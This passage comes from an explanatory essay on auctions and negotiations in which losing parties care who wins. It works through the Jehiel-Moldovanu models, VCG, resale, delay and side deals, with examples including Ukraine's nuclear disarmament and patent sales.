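The negotiations fit the 1996 model less well in other ways. According to Popadiuk and to Pifer and colleagues, Ukraine gained its leverage by delaying ratification of arms treaties rather than by threatening to sell weapons. American officials did worry that terrorists might acquire some, but they also worried about accidents, unauthorised launches and the example a nuclear Ukraine would set for other countries. These dangers would persist if Ukraine kept the weapons, so Lu's version, in which the seller's own possession does harm, fits better.

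The payments were also tied to costs. Popadiuk reports that Ukraine first estimated the cost of dismantling at $174 million, and President Bush offered $175 million in December 1992. Ukraine then raised its estimate to $1.5 billion and later to $2.8 billion, citing inflation and a poor initial analysis. American officials suspected Ukraine of changing the terms and said they would not enter a bidding war. A seller following the 1996 procedure would have based its charges on how much the payers feared the alternative, regardless of the cost of dismantling.

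In January 1994, Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the strategic warheads, and that the United States would help pay to dismantle the missiles, silos and bombers. Ukraine could reasonably have asked for both even if nobody had feared a sale. Ukraine also received general economic aid, which is harder to explain as compensation. In July 1993, Kravchuk wrote to the leading industrial countries that financial help would strongly influence his parliament's vote on the main arms treaty. Ukraine had handed over its tactical weapons quickly, and he complained afterwards that it had received nothing for them. The contrast suggests that holding out over the strategic weapons brought in money, although Ukraine's worsening economy also gave donors a reason to help.

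Russia, like Ukraine, made threats. According to a March 1993 Foreign Ministry report published by the National Security Archive (1993), Russia offered compensation only if Ukraine accepted Russian jurisdiction over the weapons. Russia also made the supply of parts needed to keep the warheads safe depend on Ukraine's agreement. In the 1996 model, only the seller can make threats.

#### What happened after the weapons had gone

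A seller that gives up an asset also gives up its threat, so it has to consider which promised payments will still arrive. Ukraine's negotiators saw this problem when Russia wanted all the warheads by 1997 but proposed to spread the deliveries of reactor fuel over 20 years. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that a Ukrainian negotiator suggested first swapping a few warheads for the equivalent amount of fuel at the same time, to show that Russia would pay.

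Ukraine couldn't exchange warheads for security in the same way. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances, but the document didn't specify what would happen if one of them broke its word. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Yuriy Kostenko, who led Ukraine's delegation in the 1993 talks with Russia, told openDemocracy that the West turned away from Ukraine after Ukraine disarmed. He believes Russia would never have considered conquering a country with even one nuclear warhead. Pifer disagrees that keeping the weapons was so simple. Ukraine would have lost Western aid, cheap loans and its partnerships with the United States and NATO during a severe economic contraction, and it would still have needed to build much of the industry that supports a nuclear force.

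The assurances were not a good form of payment, even though Pifer has the stronger case about what Ukraine could have done in 1994. A seller should prefer payments it can collect as it hands over the asset, and give little weight to promises that nobody has agreed to enforce. It should also include itself in the harm table, since Ukraine faced possible harm from Russia, which was both a payer and the recipient of the warheads. Pifer says that American and Ukrainian officials failed to foresee Russia's later attacks, and that the negotiations might have gone very differently if Ukraine's leaders had seriously expected an invasion. Other states with feared weapons have seen what happened to Ukraine and will probably demand more before giving theirs up.

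### Is this extortion?

Charging people to avoid a harm you threaten to arrange looks like extortion. In the two-incumbent example, neither incumbent would have lost anything if the asset had never existed. After paying the seller, each has lost 5, as much as if the entrant had won.

The seller could justify part of the charge by saying that it owns the asset and could lawfully sell it to the entrant, so the incumbents are paying it to give up a sale. The entrant would have paid at most 3, so this argument justifies only 3 of the 10. The incumbents pay the other 7 because they fear the sale.

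By this test, much of what Ukraine received was compensation. According to another document from the National Security Archive, its government said it did not want to control nuclear explosives but insisted that it had property rights to all the components of the warheads. The United States accepted that Ukraine was entitled to the commercial value of the uranium. Ukraine also had to pay for dismantling weapons that it had inherited rather than built. But Robin Möser, another contributor to the 2025 discussion, says Ukraine's government tried to exploit American fears of proliferation, and some of the economic aid may have been a response to that.

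A government that objects to such threats can forbid the feared sale. If the seller can't legally supply the entrant, the incumbents' worst harm falls to zero and they have no reason to pay. However, a ban also prevents sales that would do more good than harm. The government could instead let the seller charge only the party that gets the asset, which in the example halves the revenue from threats. Competition law may already prevent some payments from non-buyers between companies, since the incumbents would be paying to keep a competitor out.

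### Does it reward people for building feared assets?

The revenue formula includes every party's worst harm in full, even if the seller never sells. A seller can therefore profit from increasing the harm an asset could do. If the seller in the two-incumbent example had spent 8 developing the asset, it would collect 10 and make a profit of 2, although nobody would ever use the asset and the 8 would be wasted.

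Lu shows that the seller's maximum revenue rises with the harm others suffer if the seller keeps the asset. In the weapon example above, if each neighbour's loss rises from 5 to 8, the state can collect 16 instead of 10. Lu suggests that this helps explain why North Korea tries to convince other countries that its nuclear weapons are very powerful.

The potential payers could announce in advance that they will never pay, but they would find it hard to keep their word, because once the weapon exists, a neighbour that expects to lose 8 would rather pay 7. A more realistic policy is to pay for inherited dangerous assets but not for new ones. The payments to Ukraine did little to reward building weapons, because the Soviet Union had already built them, though they may have rewarded holding out.

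In another example from Jehiel and colleagues, the payment was a concession instead of cash. China agreed not to sell its M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries, and in return the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China. Such concessions could also encourage a country to develop weapons for export so that others will pay it not to sell them. But the United States could reimpose the embargo if China broke the agreement, whereas it couldn't easily recover cash.

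### Would the seller carry out its threats?

Suppose one of the two incumbents refuses to pay. The seller has promised to sell to the entrant in that case, and the entrant will pay at most 3. But the other incumbent would pay up to 5 for the seller to keep the asset, so the seller would earn more by breaking its promise. An incumbent that expects this will refuse and leave the other to pay, so the free riding seen in ordinary auctions returns.

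The threats in the patent example are easier to believe, though not fully credible. If A refuses to pay 517, the laboratory can sell to B for as much as 315, and B is the buyer it would choose if A were gone for good. But A would still pay more than 315, so the laboratory will be tempted to offer A a lower price. A will pay the full 517 only if it believes that refusing would end the negotiations.

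Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that the seller's revenue depends on threats it might not want to carry out. They expect that if the seller can't commit to these threats, outcomes will also be less efficient.

A threat to sell weapons may be especially hard to believe, because the sale could bring sanctions or an attack on the seller. A threat to keep them is more believable if the seller would keep them anyway. Ukraine could keep its weapons for a while by delaying ratification, without announcing a threat or finding a buyer. Keeping them permanently would have been much harder, because they were expensive to maintain and Ukraine would probably have lost Western support.

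## When the parties know things the seller does not

The threats described so far work best when the seller knows every entry in the harm table. Most sellers have to ask the parties, and a party will distort its answer if that gets it a better deal. Whether a seller can give the parties an incentive to answer honestly depends mainly on whether each party privately knows the harm it would suffer or the harm it would cause.

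Parties can have private information about the harm they would suffer or the harm they would cause. BSN presumably knew better than anyone selling Perrier shares how much it would lose if the Agnellis won, and a well-known rule can use this first kind of information to find the efficient owner. A country that wants to buy missiles knows better than its neighbours whether it would fire them or pass them on, but no rule that relies only on the buyers' own reports can make proper use of this second kind. Many real sales involve both kinds.

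### When each party knows the harm it would suffer

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, or VCG, extends the second-price auction to this case. Each party reports its stand-alone value and the harm it would suffer under each rival. The seller picks the efficient owner according to these reports and charges each party an amount equal to the loss its report causes the others. That loss is the best total the others could get if this party couldn't own the asset and its losses didn't count, minus the total they get under the chosen owner.

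In the three-firm patent example, A is the efficient owner. Without A, B and C would do best with B as owner, for a combined payoff of 276 − 76 = 200. With A as owner, they lose 222. A therefore pays 200 + 222 = 422 and gains 19. B and C pay nothing, because their reports don't change the outcome. The laboratory earns 35 more than in the ascending auction, but 95 less than it could collect with threats.

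A has no reason to lie. Its gain of 19 is the total for all three firms, 219, minus the 200 that B and C could have had without it. A's report cannot change the 200, so A does best when the total is as large as possible, and an honest report achieves that. The same reasoning applies to every party, whatever the others report.

Losers sometimes pay as well. Suppose an entrant values an asset at 3, and two incumbents with no use for it would each lose 2 if the entrant got it. A sale would have a total value of 3 − 4 = −1, so the seller keeps the asset. If one incumbent's loss didn't count, a sale would be worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the entrant and the other incumbent combined, so each incumbent pays 1 for blocking it.

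VCG also gives a party no strategic reason to stay away. Staying away has the same effect as reporting no value and no harm, and that report is never better for the party than the truth.

However, the rule often earns the seller little. If each incumbent would lose 5 instead of 2, either one's loss alone would block the sale, so neither changes the outcome and neither pays. A seller using threats would collect 10.

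The guarantee of honesty also holds only when the parties act alone. Suppose the entrant values the asset at 30 and each of the two incumbents would lose 2 if the entrant got it. If both incumbents claim they would lose 40, the seller keeps the asset and charges them nothing, and a sale with a net gain of 26 doesn't happen.

### Why the most profitable rule is hard to find

In a standard auction, a bidder's private information is a single number, its value for the asset. To keep bidders honest, the seller mainly has to make sure that a higher value never lowers the chance of winning. If there are three bidders and their harms are also private, each bidder privately knows three numbers: its own value and its loss if each of the two rivals wins.

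In their 1999 paper, Jehiel and colleagues work out what must hold for bidders to report honestly in that case. If A's loss from B winning rises by 1, A's expected payoff must fall by the probability that B wins. If A's value rises by 1, its expected payoff must rise by the probability that A wins. A's expected payoff must also end up the same whichever of the two is raised first. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, compare this with climbing a mountain, where the height gained doesn't depend on the path. A seller that adjusts the odds for one kind of bidder must therefore adjust them for many others, and nobody has a general solution.

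Jehiel and colleagues solve a simpler problem, in which bidders look alike beforehand, each submits a single number and the seller always sells. Under a standard condition on how bidders' types are distributed, the second-price auction earns the seller the most. With only two bidders, limiting each to a single number does not reduce the seller's revenue.

The seller can use a single threat to get a bidder to take part, whatever its private harms, even though the bidder's outside option depends on them. The threat only has to persuade the *critical type*, the bidder with the lowest possible value and the mildest possible harms. The seller announces fixed odds for which rival will get the asset if this bidder refuses, and sets each rival's odds at least as high as the critical type would face by taking part. A bidder that fears some rival more than the critical type does then has even more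 to lose by refusing.

For the same reason, the best entry fee in this auction is zero when losers suffer harm. A bidder of the critical type never wins and suffers the same harm whether or not it attends, so any fee would keep that bidder from attending.

#### Threats that make private information irrelevant

A well-chosen threat can sometimes determine who gets the asset as well as how much the seller collects. Figueroa and Skreta (2007), in *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design*, imagine a developer with a technology that only company A can use profitably. The technology is worth $500,000 − $500,000c to A, where A's private cost level c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without a threat, the developer's best asking price is $250,000. A accepts half the time, so the developer earns $125,000 on average, and the technology goes unused the other half.

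Now suppose the developer could also make the technology open source, which would give A a payoff of $100,000 − $1,000,000c. A would prefer this to nobody having the technology only if its costs were below 0.1. The developer announces that if A refuses to buy, it will toss a coin to decide whether to keep the technology or release it. Refusing then gives A $50,000 − $500,000c on average. Whatever its costs, A is $450,000 better off owning the technology than refusing, so the developer can charge $450,000 and always sell.

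The threat works because higher costs reduce A's payoff from refusing by the same amount as its payoff from owning. It is also believable, because the developer earns nothing from either option once A has refused. If open-sourcing instead reduced A's payoff by $100,000 regardless of its costs, the developer could collect an extra $100,000, but A would still buy only half the time.

Threats can also lead a seller to sell too often. In another of their examples, two firms compete for an advertising slot. A firm with cost c gains 1 − c from the slot and loses 2c if its rival gets it. If the seller threatens to give the slot to the rival of any firm that refuses, the most profitable rule is to sell to the first firm when its cost is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5, although the firms' total gain is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Figueroa and Skreta (2009), in *The role of optimal threats in auction design*,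 conclude that the most profitable rule may be efficient or may lead to too many sales, depending on how the buyer's outside option varies with what the buyer knows.

### When each party knows the harm it would cause

VCG works for the patent only if B and C know that A's ownership would cost each of them 111. Their loss depends on how much the patent would cut A's costs, and A may be the only firm that knows this.

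If the size of the cut were A's only secret, the laboratory could infer it from A's value, since a cut of 12 is worth 441 and a cut of 8 is worth 276. But Jehiel and colleagues point out in their 1996 paper that a buyer may also have to invest in new machines. The investment lowers the buyer's value without changing the harm to its rivals. A firm that gets a cut of 12 after spending 165 on machines has a value of 441 − 165 = 276, the same as a firm that gets a cut of 8 and needs no machines. The first firm would cost each rival 111 and the second would cost each rival 76.

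The laboratory would like to favour the second firm, but the two firms want the same things. Each gains 276 from the patent and neither bears the harm it causes, so any report that is best for one is also best for the other.

Perhaps the laboratory could pay for honesty by giving firms that admit to being harmful a lower chance of winning at a lower price. Suppose it faces one buyer, keeps the patent if it doesn't sell, and offers two deals:

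- for a firm that says it is less harmful, a 60% chance of the patent for a payment of 127.6
- for a firm that says it is more harmful, a 50% chance for a payment of 100

A firm with a value of 276 gains 38 from either deal, so it has no reason to lie. But a firm with a value of 300 prefers the first deal and a firm with a value of 250 prefers the second, regardless of how harmful each firm is, so the seller can learn about a firm's value from its choice but not about the harm it would do.

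No other menu avoids this problem. Any two buyers with the same value must have the same expected payoff, since otherwise one would copy the other's report. When a buyer's value rises by 1, its expected payoff rises by its chance of winning. Since more and less dangerous buyers have equal expected payoffs at every value, their chances of winning must also be equal, except perhaps at isolated values. Jehiel and colleagues prove this for any rule in which buyers take part voluntarily and report honestly.

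The seller can still use what it knows about a buyer beforehand, such as a bad record, and whatever the buyer's value reveals. If more harmful buyers tend to have higher values, for example, the seller can allow for the greater expected harm when deciding whether to sell to a buyer with a high value.

The seller uses reports of danger only to choose a threat. If one of several buyers refuses to take part, the seller wants to give the asset to the most dangerous of the others. Asher Wolinsky pointed out to the three economists that buyers would exaggerate their danger if the asset were free. The economists therefore charge the new owner its reported value plus the second-highest reported danger. A buyer then gains nothing from either exaggerating its danger or reporting it honestly.

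### A worked example with two buyers

Jehiel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two buyers. Each values the asset at between 0 and 1 and, if it gets the asset, would cause the other a harm between 0 and 1. Every number in these ranges is equally likely, and a buyer's value is unrelated to the harm it would cause. The asset is worth nothing to the seller.

In the standard theory, a seller who can't see a buyer's value v has to let the buyer keep some of the gain, so selling to that buyer is worth only 2v − 1 to the seller. If a sale harmed no one, the seller should sell only if the higher value is at least 1/2. Here, a sale also harms the losing buyer by 1/2 on average, which reduces what the seller can charge the loser by the same amount. The seller should then sell only if 2v − 1 − 1/2 is at least zero, which raises the reserve from 1/2 to 3/4.

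The seller threatens that if one buyer refuses to take part, the other will get the asset. A buyer that refuses therefore has an expected harm of 1/2. A buyer with a value below 3/4 never wins, but if it takes part, its rival gets the asset only a quarter of the time, so its expected harm falls to 1/8. The seller can charge it the difference, 3/8.

The seller can run the sale by collecting 3/8 from each buyer and then holding a second-price auction with a reserve of 3/4. Buyers with values of at least 3/4 bid their value plus the average harm of 1/2, as in the ordinary auction with a reserve. The seller earns 107/96 on average, or about 1.11, which is more than the asset could be worth to either buyer. About two-thirds of this revenue comes from the fees. Without the harm, the best auction would earn 5/12, or about 0.42.

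Jehiel and colleagues don't calculate how much value minus harm the sale produces, but their assumptions are enough to work it out:

| Rule | Chance of a sale | Average value minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sees everything and sells to the buyer with the largest value minus harm, if positive | 75% | 17/60 (0.283) |
| Danger is private; seller sells to the higher value if it exceeds 1/2 | 75% | 5/24 (0.208) |
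| Seller maximises revenue and sells to the higher value if it exceeds 3/4 | 44% | 1/6 (0.167) |
| Seller always sells to the higher value | 100% | 1/6 (0.167) |

For the first row, the chance that a given buyer's value exceeds its harm by more than d is (1 − d)²/2. The chance that at least one buyer's does is (1 − d)² − (1 − d)⁴/4. Integrating this over d from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 − 1/20 = 17/60.

In the other rows, the seller can't respond to danger, so a sale to a buyer with value v produces v − 1/2 on average. The best rule is to sell whenever the higher value exceeds 1/2. The higher value, m, has density 2m, so the average total is the integral of (m − 1/2) × 2m from the reserve up to 1. This gives 5/24 for a reserve of 1/2, and 1/6 for a reserve of 3/4 or zero.

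When danger is private information, even a seller who cares only about efficiency loses about a quarter of the total that a fully informed seller could achieve. A seller who pursues revenue loses another 0.042. By coincidence, the seller who holds out for 3/4 does exactly as badly as one who always sells.

#### Selling too often and too rarely

A seller that maximises revenue can sell when it would be better to keep the asset, and can keep it when it would be better to sell. If the higher value is 0.8 and that buyer would cause a harm of 0.95, the seller sells, and the value minus the harm is −0.15. In the example, about 12% of its sales do more harm than good. If the higher value is 0.7 and that buyer would cause a harm of only 0.1, the seller keeps the asset and a net gain of 0.6 is lost. In 61% of the cases where the seller keeps the asset, selling to at least one of the buyers would have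 done more good than harm.

The seller may also choose the wrong buyer. A buyer with a value of 0.9 and a harm of 0.9 beats one with a value of 0.85 and a harm of 0.1.

The seller sells too rarely partly to keep the price up, as in auctions without externalities, and partly because buyers will pay a larger fee if taking part makes a harmful sale less likely. In the standard theory, a seller facing similar buyers never sells too often. Here the seller sometimes does, because some buyers are much more dangerous than average and the seller can respond only to the average danger.

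### Why the problem is general

In the published version of *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) proved that this difficulty goes well beyond auctions. If each party's private information consists of more than one number and affects the other parties' payoffs, a rule that gives every party a reason to be honest and always reaches the efficient outcome exists only in special cases, such as a certain kind of symmetry between the parties. In general, the efficient outcome depends on information that its holder has no selfish reason to reveal, or gives that information a different weight than the holder would. The theorem doesn't apply to VCG when parties know only the harm they would suffer, because their information then affects nobody else's payoff. The theorem assumes that each party's information is independent of the others'. It also doesn't establish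 the size of the loss, which may be small if buyers are all about equally dangerous.

Efficiency is easier to reach if each party's private information is a single number. The main requirement is that when a change in this number makes a party want the asset more, it also makes that party a better owner. The patent meets this condition if nobody needs new machines, because a larger cost cut raises the owner's profit by more than it lowers its rivals' profits. A weapon might not meet it. If each extra unit of military skill is worth 1 to the owner but harms its neighbours by 2, the least skilled buyer is the best owner and the most skilled buyer will pay the most. No rule can then favour the less skilled buyer, because the more skilled one would report the same skill level.

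### What inspection, liability and outside evidence would change

All these results assume that the seller can learn how dangerous the buyers are only from what the buyers say. In the two-buyer example, an inspection that measured danger before the sale would raise the best achievable total from 0.208 to 0.283, so it would be worth up to 0.075 to a seller that cared only about efficiency.

A seller that maximises revenue would pay less for inspection. With inspection, it would compare 2v − 1 with each buyer's actual harm instead of the average. Its revenue would rise by 0.040, while the total would rise by 0.058, so it may inspect too little, and a regulator may have to require inspection. Safe buyers would also have a reason to volunteer for inspection if the seller favoured those who passed.

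*Liability* makes the owner pay for the harm it causes. If the owner fully compensates the losers, they no longer care who wins, and each buyer's gain from owning the asset becomes its value minus the harm. An ordinary second-price auction with no reserve then reaches the full 17/60. But it earns the seller only 1/20 on average, compared with 107/96 before, because the seller can no longer charge buyers for their fear of someone else winning. We could therefore expect a seller to oppose a liability rule that helps everyone else.

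Partial liability helps less. Suppose an owner pays for half the harm. A buyer who values the asset at 0.9 and would cause harm of 0.6 then gains 0.6 from owning it, and so does a harmless buyer who values it at 0.6. The seller still can't tell them apart, though selling to the first would produce a net benefit of 0.3 and selling to the second 0.6. Liability is partial in practice whenever the harm could exceed what the owner can pay or nobody can prove who caused it.

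*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) showed that payments made after the allocation can have a similar effect. The seller first allocates the asset based on the parties' reports. After experiencing the results, the parties report how they fared, and the seller uses these new reports to set the final payments. A buyer that hid the danger it posed then pays for the harm its victims report.

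Jehiel and Moldovanu find this insight valuable but the mechanism fragile. The second report affects only other people's payments, so a party is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. A loser with a grudge could exaggerate its losses without affecting its own payment. The harm may also take years to appear and be hard to verify. They compare the scheme to settling the price of a used car after a year of driving it.

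Outside evidence can help even if it is imperfect and arrives after the sale, provided that dangerous and safe buyers expect different evidence. The seller can ask each buyer to bet on what the evidence will show. In their survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu describe a *logarithmic scoring rule*, which pays a buyer a fixed sum plus a multiple k of the logarithm of the probability the buyer gave to the actual outcome. A buyer maximises its expected payment under this rule by reporting its true beliefs.

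Suppose a later investigation would find problems with 80% of dangerous buyers and 20% of safe ones. A dangerous buyer that bets like a safe one lowers the payment it expects to receive by about 0.83k. The seller can make k large enough that this loss outweighs any gain from passing as safe. The two buyers with equal values now want different things because they expect to win different bets.

But weaker evidence requires much larger bets. If the figures were 52% and 48%, the lie would cost only 0.0032k, so k would have to be about 260 times as large. A buyer can't credibly make a bet it can't afford to lose, and Jehiel and Moldovanu note that if payments are limited, the impossibility result holds again when the evidence is weak enough.

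The parties may also hold useful evidence about one another. In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities*, Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite (2023) study buyers who know their own values and the harms they would suffer, but who also have private clues about conditions that affect everyone. VCG alone fails here because one buyer's clue changes what the asset is worth to another. The paper's solution is a two-stage mechanism.

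Bets on evidence also depend on a dangerous buyer expecting to be found out. A dangerous buyer that is confident of fooling the investigators will make the same bet as a safe one, so the seller will learn nothing from the bet until the investigation is over.

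## Resale, delay and side deals after the rules are set

The procedures described so far end when the seller hands over the asset. In practice the new owner can often sell it again, the seller can drop its announced plan when a better offer arrives, and the parties can pay each other on the side.

When losers care who owns an asset, the outcome can be inefficient even if the asset can be resold, though it may still not depend on who owned the asset at the start. Many economists would expect resale to help, because a party that should own the asset could buy it from one that shouldn't. Under the Coase theorem, such trades lead to an efficient outcome whoever the starting owner is.

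### Resale can take the asset to the wrong owner

In *Resale markets and the assignment of property rights* (1999), Jehiel and Moldovanu study an asset that can change hands many times before a deadline, when whoever holds it must use it. In each round the current owner proposes a deal, which may include payments from parties other than the buyer. If anyone the owner approaches refuses, the owner keeps the asset until the next round. Nobody can make a binding promise about later rounds.

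Their survey gives an example with four firms:

| Final owner | Stand-alone value | Loss to 1 | Loss to 2 | Loss to 3 | Loss to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | 10.1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | 9 | 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 6 |
| Firm 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 6 |

Firm 1 is the efficient owner and harms nobody. But if there are at least two rounds of trading, firm 2 ends up with the asset, no matter who owns it first.

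In the last round, a refusal means that the current owner will use the asset, so each firm compares a proposed sale with that outcome. The owner looks for the deal that leaves it best off, and it doesn't have to consult firms that would lose from it.

| Owner in the last round | Best deal | Owner's payoff | Payoff from keeping the asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | Sell to 2 for 10.1 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
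| Firm 2 | Sell to 3 for 10 and collect 1 from 4 | 11 | 10.1 |
| Firm 3 | Sell to 2 for 10.1 and collect 1 from 1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Firm 4 | Sell to 3 for 10 | 9 | 7 |

Firm 1's payoff is the price of 10.1 minus the 1 it loses when firm 2 uses the asset. Firm 3 will pay firm 2 its value of 9 plus the 1 it would lose if firm 2 kept the asset. Firm 4 adds 1 because it would lose 2 if firm 2 kept the asset but only 1 if firm 3 had it. When firm 4 is the seller, it gets 9 by selling to firm 3. The survey has it sell to firm 2 instead, which would leave it with only 8.1 (10.1 − 2). Correcting this doesn't affect who ends up with the asset.

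With only one round, the final owner still depends on the first owner. If there is an earlier round, the firms can anticipate the last one. If firm 2 has the asset and waits, it will sell to firm 3, which is the worst outcome for firm 1. Firm 1 will therefore buy the asset now for 11.1 and sell it back to firm 2 for 10.1 in the last round, in effect paying firm 2 to keep it from firm 3. If firm 4 has the asset, it also gains by selling early to firm 1 or firm 3, either of which would sell to firm 2 in the last round. Adding more rounds before these two gives no firm a profitable way to change the result.

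Firms 3 and 4 would together lose 3 if firm 1 sold to firm 2, while firm 1 would gain only 2.6. They would therefore be willing to pay firm 1 enough to make it keep the asset, if it could commit to not selling. But if they paid early, firm 1 could take their money and still sell in the next round. If firm 1 asked them to pay in the last round, they could safely refuse, because it would have no time left to sell.

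### Giving every affected party a veto

The result changes if every firm must approve a change of owner. To sell to firm 2, firm 1 would then have to pay firms 3 and 4 at least 3 in compensation. That is more than the 2.6 it would gain, so it keeps the asset.

If firm 2 has the asset instead, the other firms can pay it to sell to firm 1. Firm 1 will pay 7.5, its value plus the harm it avoids. Firm 3 will pay 1 and firm 4 will pay 2, which brings the offer to 10.5, and firm 2 needs only 10.1. With a veto, a sale goes through only if the winners can compensate all the losers, so only sales that raise the firms' total payoff are possible. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the efficient owner then ends up with the asset.

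Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, dropped the model's deadline, allowed more than one asset, and let parties other than the owner propose deals. Owners benefit from an asset for as long as they hold it. If the parties are patient enough, the starting point still makes no difference in the long run, but the asset may settle with an inefficient owner or keep changing hands forever.

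In one example, an asset is worth 7 to X, 6 to Y and 7 to Z. Y loses 3 if Z owns it, and there are no other harms. X is the efficient owner, with a total value of 7, but Y ends up with the asset and won't sell it to X.

If Y sold the asset to X, X could resell it to Z. Y would then pay Z up to 9 to get it back, and Z would accept anything above 7. If they split the difference, Z gets 8. Z would therefore pay X up to 8, and X would rather sell than keep an asset it values at 7. Y would have to buy the asset back for 8 and would end up with 6 − 8 = −2. X and Y together would have at most 8 − 2 = 6, no more than Y has already. If X could promise never to sell to Z, X and Y would have 7 to share.

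Gomes and Jehiel found that resale does reach the efficient owner if no group can move the asset away from that owner, in one step or several, and leave a party outside the group worse off than before. Firm A meets this condition in the first patent example. B and C each lose 111 when A owns the patent, which is their worst outcome, so nobody can make them pay by threatening to move it elsewhere. X doesn't meet the condition, because Y loses nothing when X owns the patent and would be worse off after a sale to Z. Resale may therefore work better when the efficient owner is the one everyone else dislikes most.

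When the condition fails, the outcome depends partly on who usually makes the offers. The efficient owner may still keep the asset, but can lose it if different parties usually make the offers.

By the same logic, a group can abandon the outcome that every member likes best. In another example, three legislators choose among four policies, and any two of them can change the policy. One policy gives each legislator 1.6 per session. Each of the others gives one legislator 1.5, another 1 and the third nothing. Two legislators who leave the best policy give up 0.7 between them, but the third, left with nothing, would then pay to change the policy again. If all three are patient enough, they cycle through the three worse policies and never return to the best one. Requiring unanimous consent to leave the best policy would keep it in place.

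These results are about parties who know all the numbers and look many steps ahead. They show how resale can fail without bad information or bad luck, but not how often it does.

### Why buyers wait for each other

A seller that negotiates with buyers one at a time has no auction rules to force a decision. The International Olympic Committee sells American broadcasting rights this way, and the networks that lose have reason to care who wins. The newspaper *Variety* estimated in 1994 that CBS's coverage of the Lillehammer Winter Games cost Fox $3 million in advertising revenue, ABC $8–10 million and NBC $12–14 million. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995), in *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation*, use this case to introduce a model of such negotiations.

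In the model, the seller meets one randomly chosen buyer at a time and names a price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. If no sale happens within a fixed number of meetings, it keeps the asset, which is worth nothing to the seller. The seller can't commit to a price or a threat.

These numbers are invented but fit the paper's main example. Two incumbents each value the asset at 13, and an entrant values it at 4. Each incumbent loses 3 if the other gets the asset and 24 if the entrant does. The entrant loses nothing if an incumbent wins.

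| Meetings left, including this one | Most an incumbent will pay | What the seller expects if it waits | What the seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0 | Sells to whichever buyer it meets |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | Sells only to an incumbent |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | Sells only to an incumbent |
| 4 or more | 18.7 | 19.3 | Waits |

At the last meeting, the incumbent knows that nobody will get the asset if it refuses, so it pays no more than 13. The seller will also sell to the entrant for 4, since it gains nothing by holding out.

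If an incumbent refuses with two meetings left, the last meeting is equally likely to be with that incumbent, the other incumbent or the entrant. These outcomes would cost it 0, 3 and 24 respectively, an average of 9, so it will pay 13 + 9 = 22 to settle the matter now.

With three meetings left, the incumbent risks less by refusing, because the seller may sell to the other incumbent at the next meeting. Its expected loss falls to 7, and the most it will pay falls to 20. With four left, the other incumbent has one more chance to buy, so the most the incumbent will pay falls to 18.7. The seller can expect 19.3 by waiting until three meetings are left, so it makes no acceptable offer before then.

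However long the talks are, no sale takes place until the last three meetings, because each incumbent hopes the other will pay to keep the asset from the entrant, as in the auctions with free riding. The seller then has a 1 in 27 chance of meeting the entrant three times in a row and selling the asset to it. A sale to an incumbent produces a total of 13 − 3 = 10, and a sale to the entrant produces 4 − 48 = −44, so the chance of a sale to the entrant lowers the expected total by 2.

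Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that long talks of this kind almost always follow one of two patterns. Either the seller waits until shortly before the deadline, or it makes serious offers to a single buyer in almost every round and sells to that buyer with near certainty. Even then, the buyer need not be the efficient owner. Without externalities, there would be no delay, and the buyer with the highest value would almost certainly get the asset.

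Delay does no harm in this version because the parties don't care when the sale happens. If they care a little, the seller still waits when the deadline is near, but waiting through very long talks is not worthwhile, so it has to start making acceptable offers earlier. *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) finds that delays can arise even without a deadline when losers suffer harm.

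Later work makes that last result look less general. Björnerstedt and Westermark (2009), in *Stationary equilibria in bargaining with externalities*, studied talks without a deadline in which the parties follow the same strategy at every point, possibly choosing at random between actions. They found delay only when a sale strongly benefits the losing buyers. So there is most reason to expect delay over a feared asset when there is a known deadline. If such talks stall until the last moment, that doesn't necessarily mean the parties lack information or are bargaining badly.

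### Why side deals may never settle

The waiting would end if one incumbent bought the asset and the other paid part of the price. Such deals can be hard to make even when governments encourage them. During the competition for South Korea's high-speed railway, France and Germany pressed their bidders, GEC-Alsthom and Siemens, to cooperate. Jehiel and Moldovanu recount that both companies refused, although they could have bid less aggressively and shared the profits.

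They also show that even if everyone can communicate freely, make payments and form any group they like, there may be no agreement that all of them will stick to. The *core* is economists' term for the set of agreements that no group can improve on for all its members by breaking away. When harm depends on who owns the asset, the core is often empty.

Suppose a seller, S, has an asset that is worth nothing to S. A values the asset at 4 and harms nobody by owning it. B values it at 6, but C would lose 3 if B owned it. A is the efficient owner, because the total value to all four parties is 4 if A owns the asset and 3 if B does. A stable agreement would have to divide 4 among the four parties, because if an agreement produced less, another agreement could make all of them better off.

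But consider what each group could get by itself:

- S, A and C can sell the asset to A and share 4. They won't accept less, so B can get at most 0.
- S, A and B can sell it to B and share 6, leaving C to suffer the harm. They won't accept less than 6 out of a total of 4, so C can get at most −2.
- B and C can agree that B won't buy. No other sale harms them, so together they can be sure of at least 0.

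Under the first two conditions, B and C together get at most −2, but under the third they get at least 0, so no division of the gains satisfies all three.

A possible sequence of offers shows how the agreements unravel:

| Agreement | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S sells to A for 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B offers S 5 and buys the asset | 5 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| C pays B 2 not to buy, and S sells to A for 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
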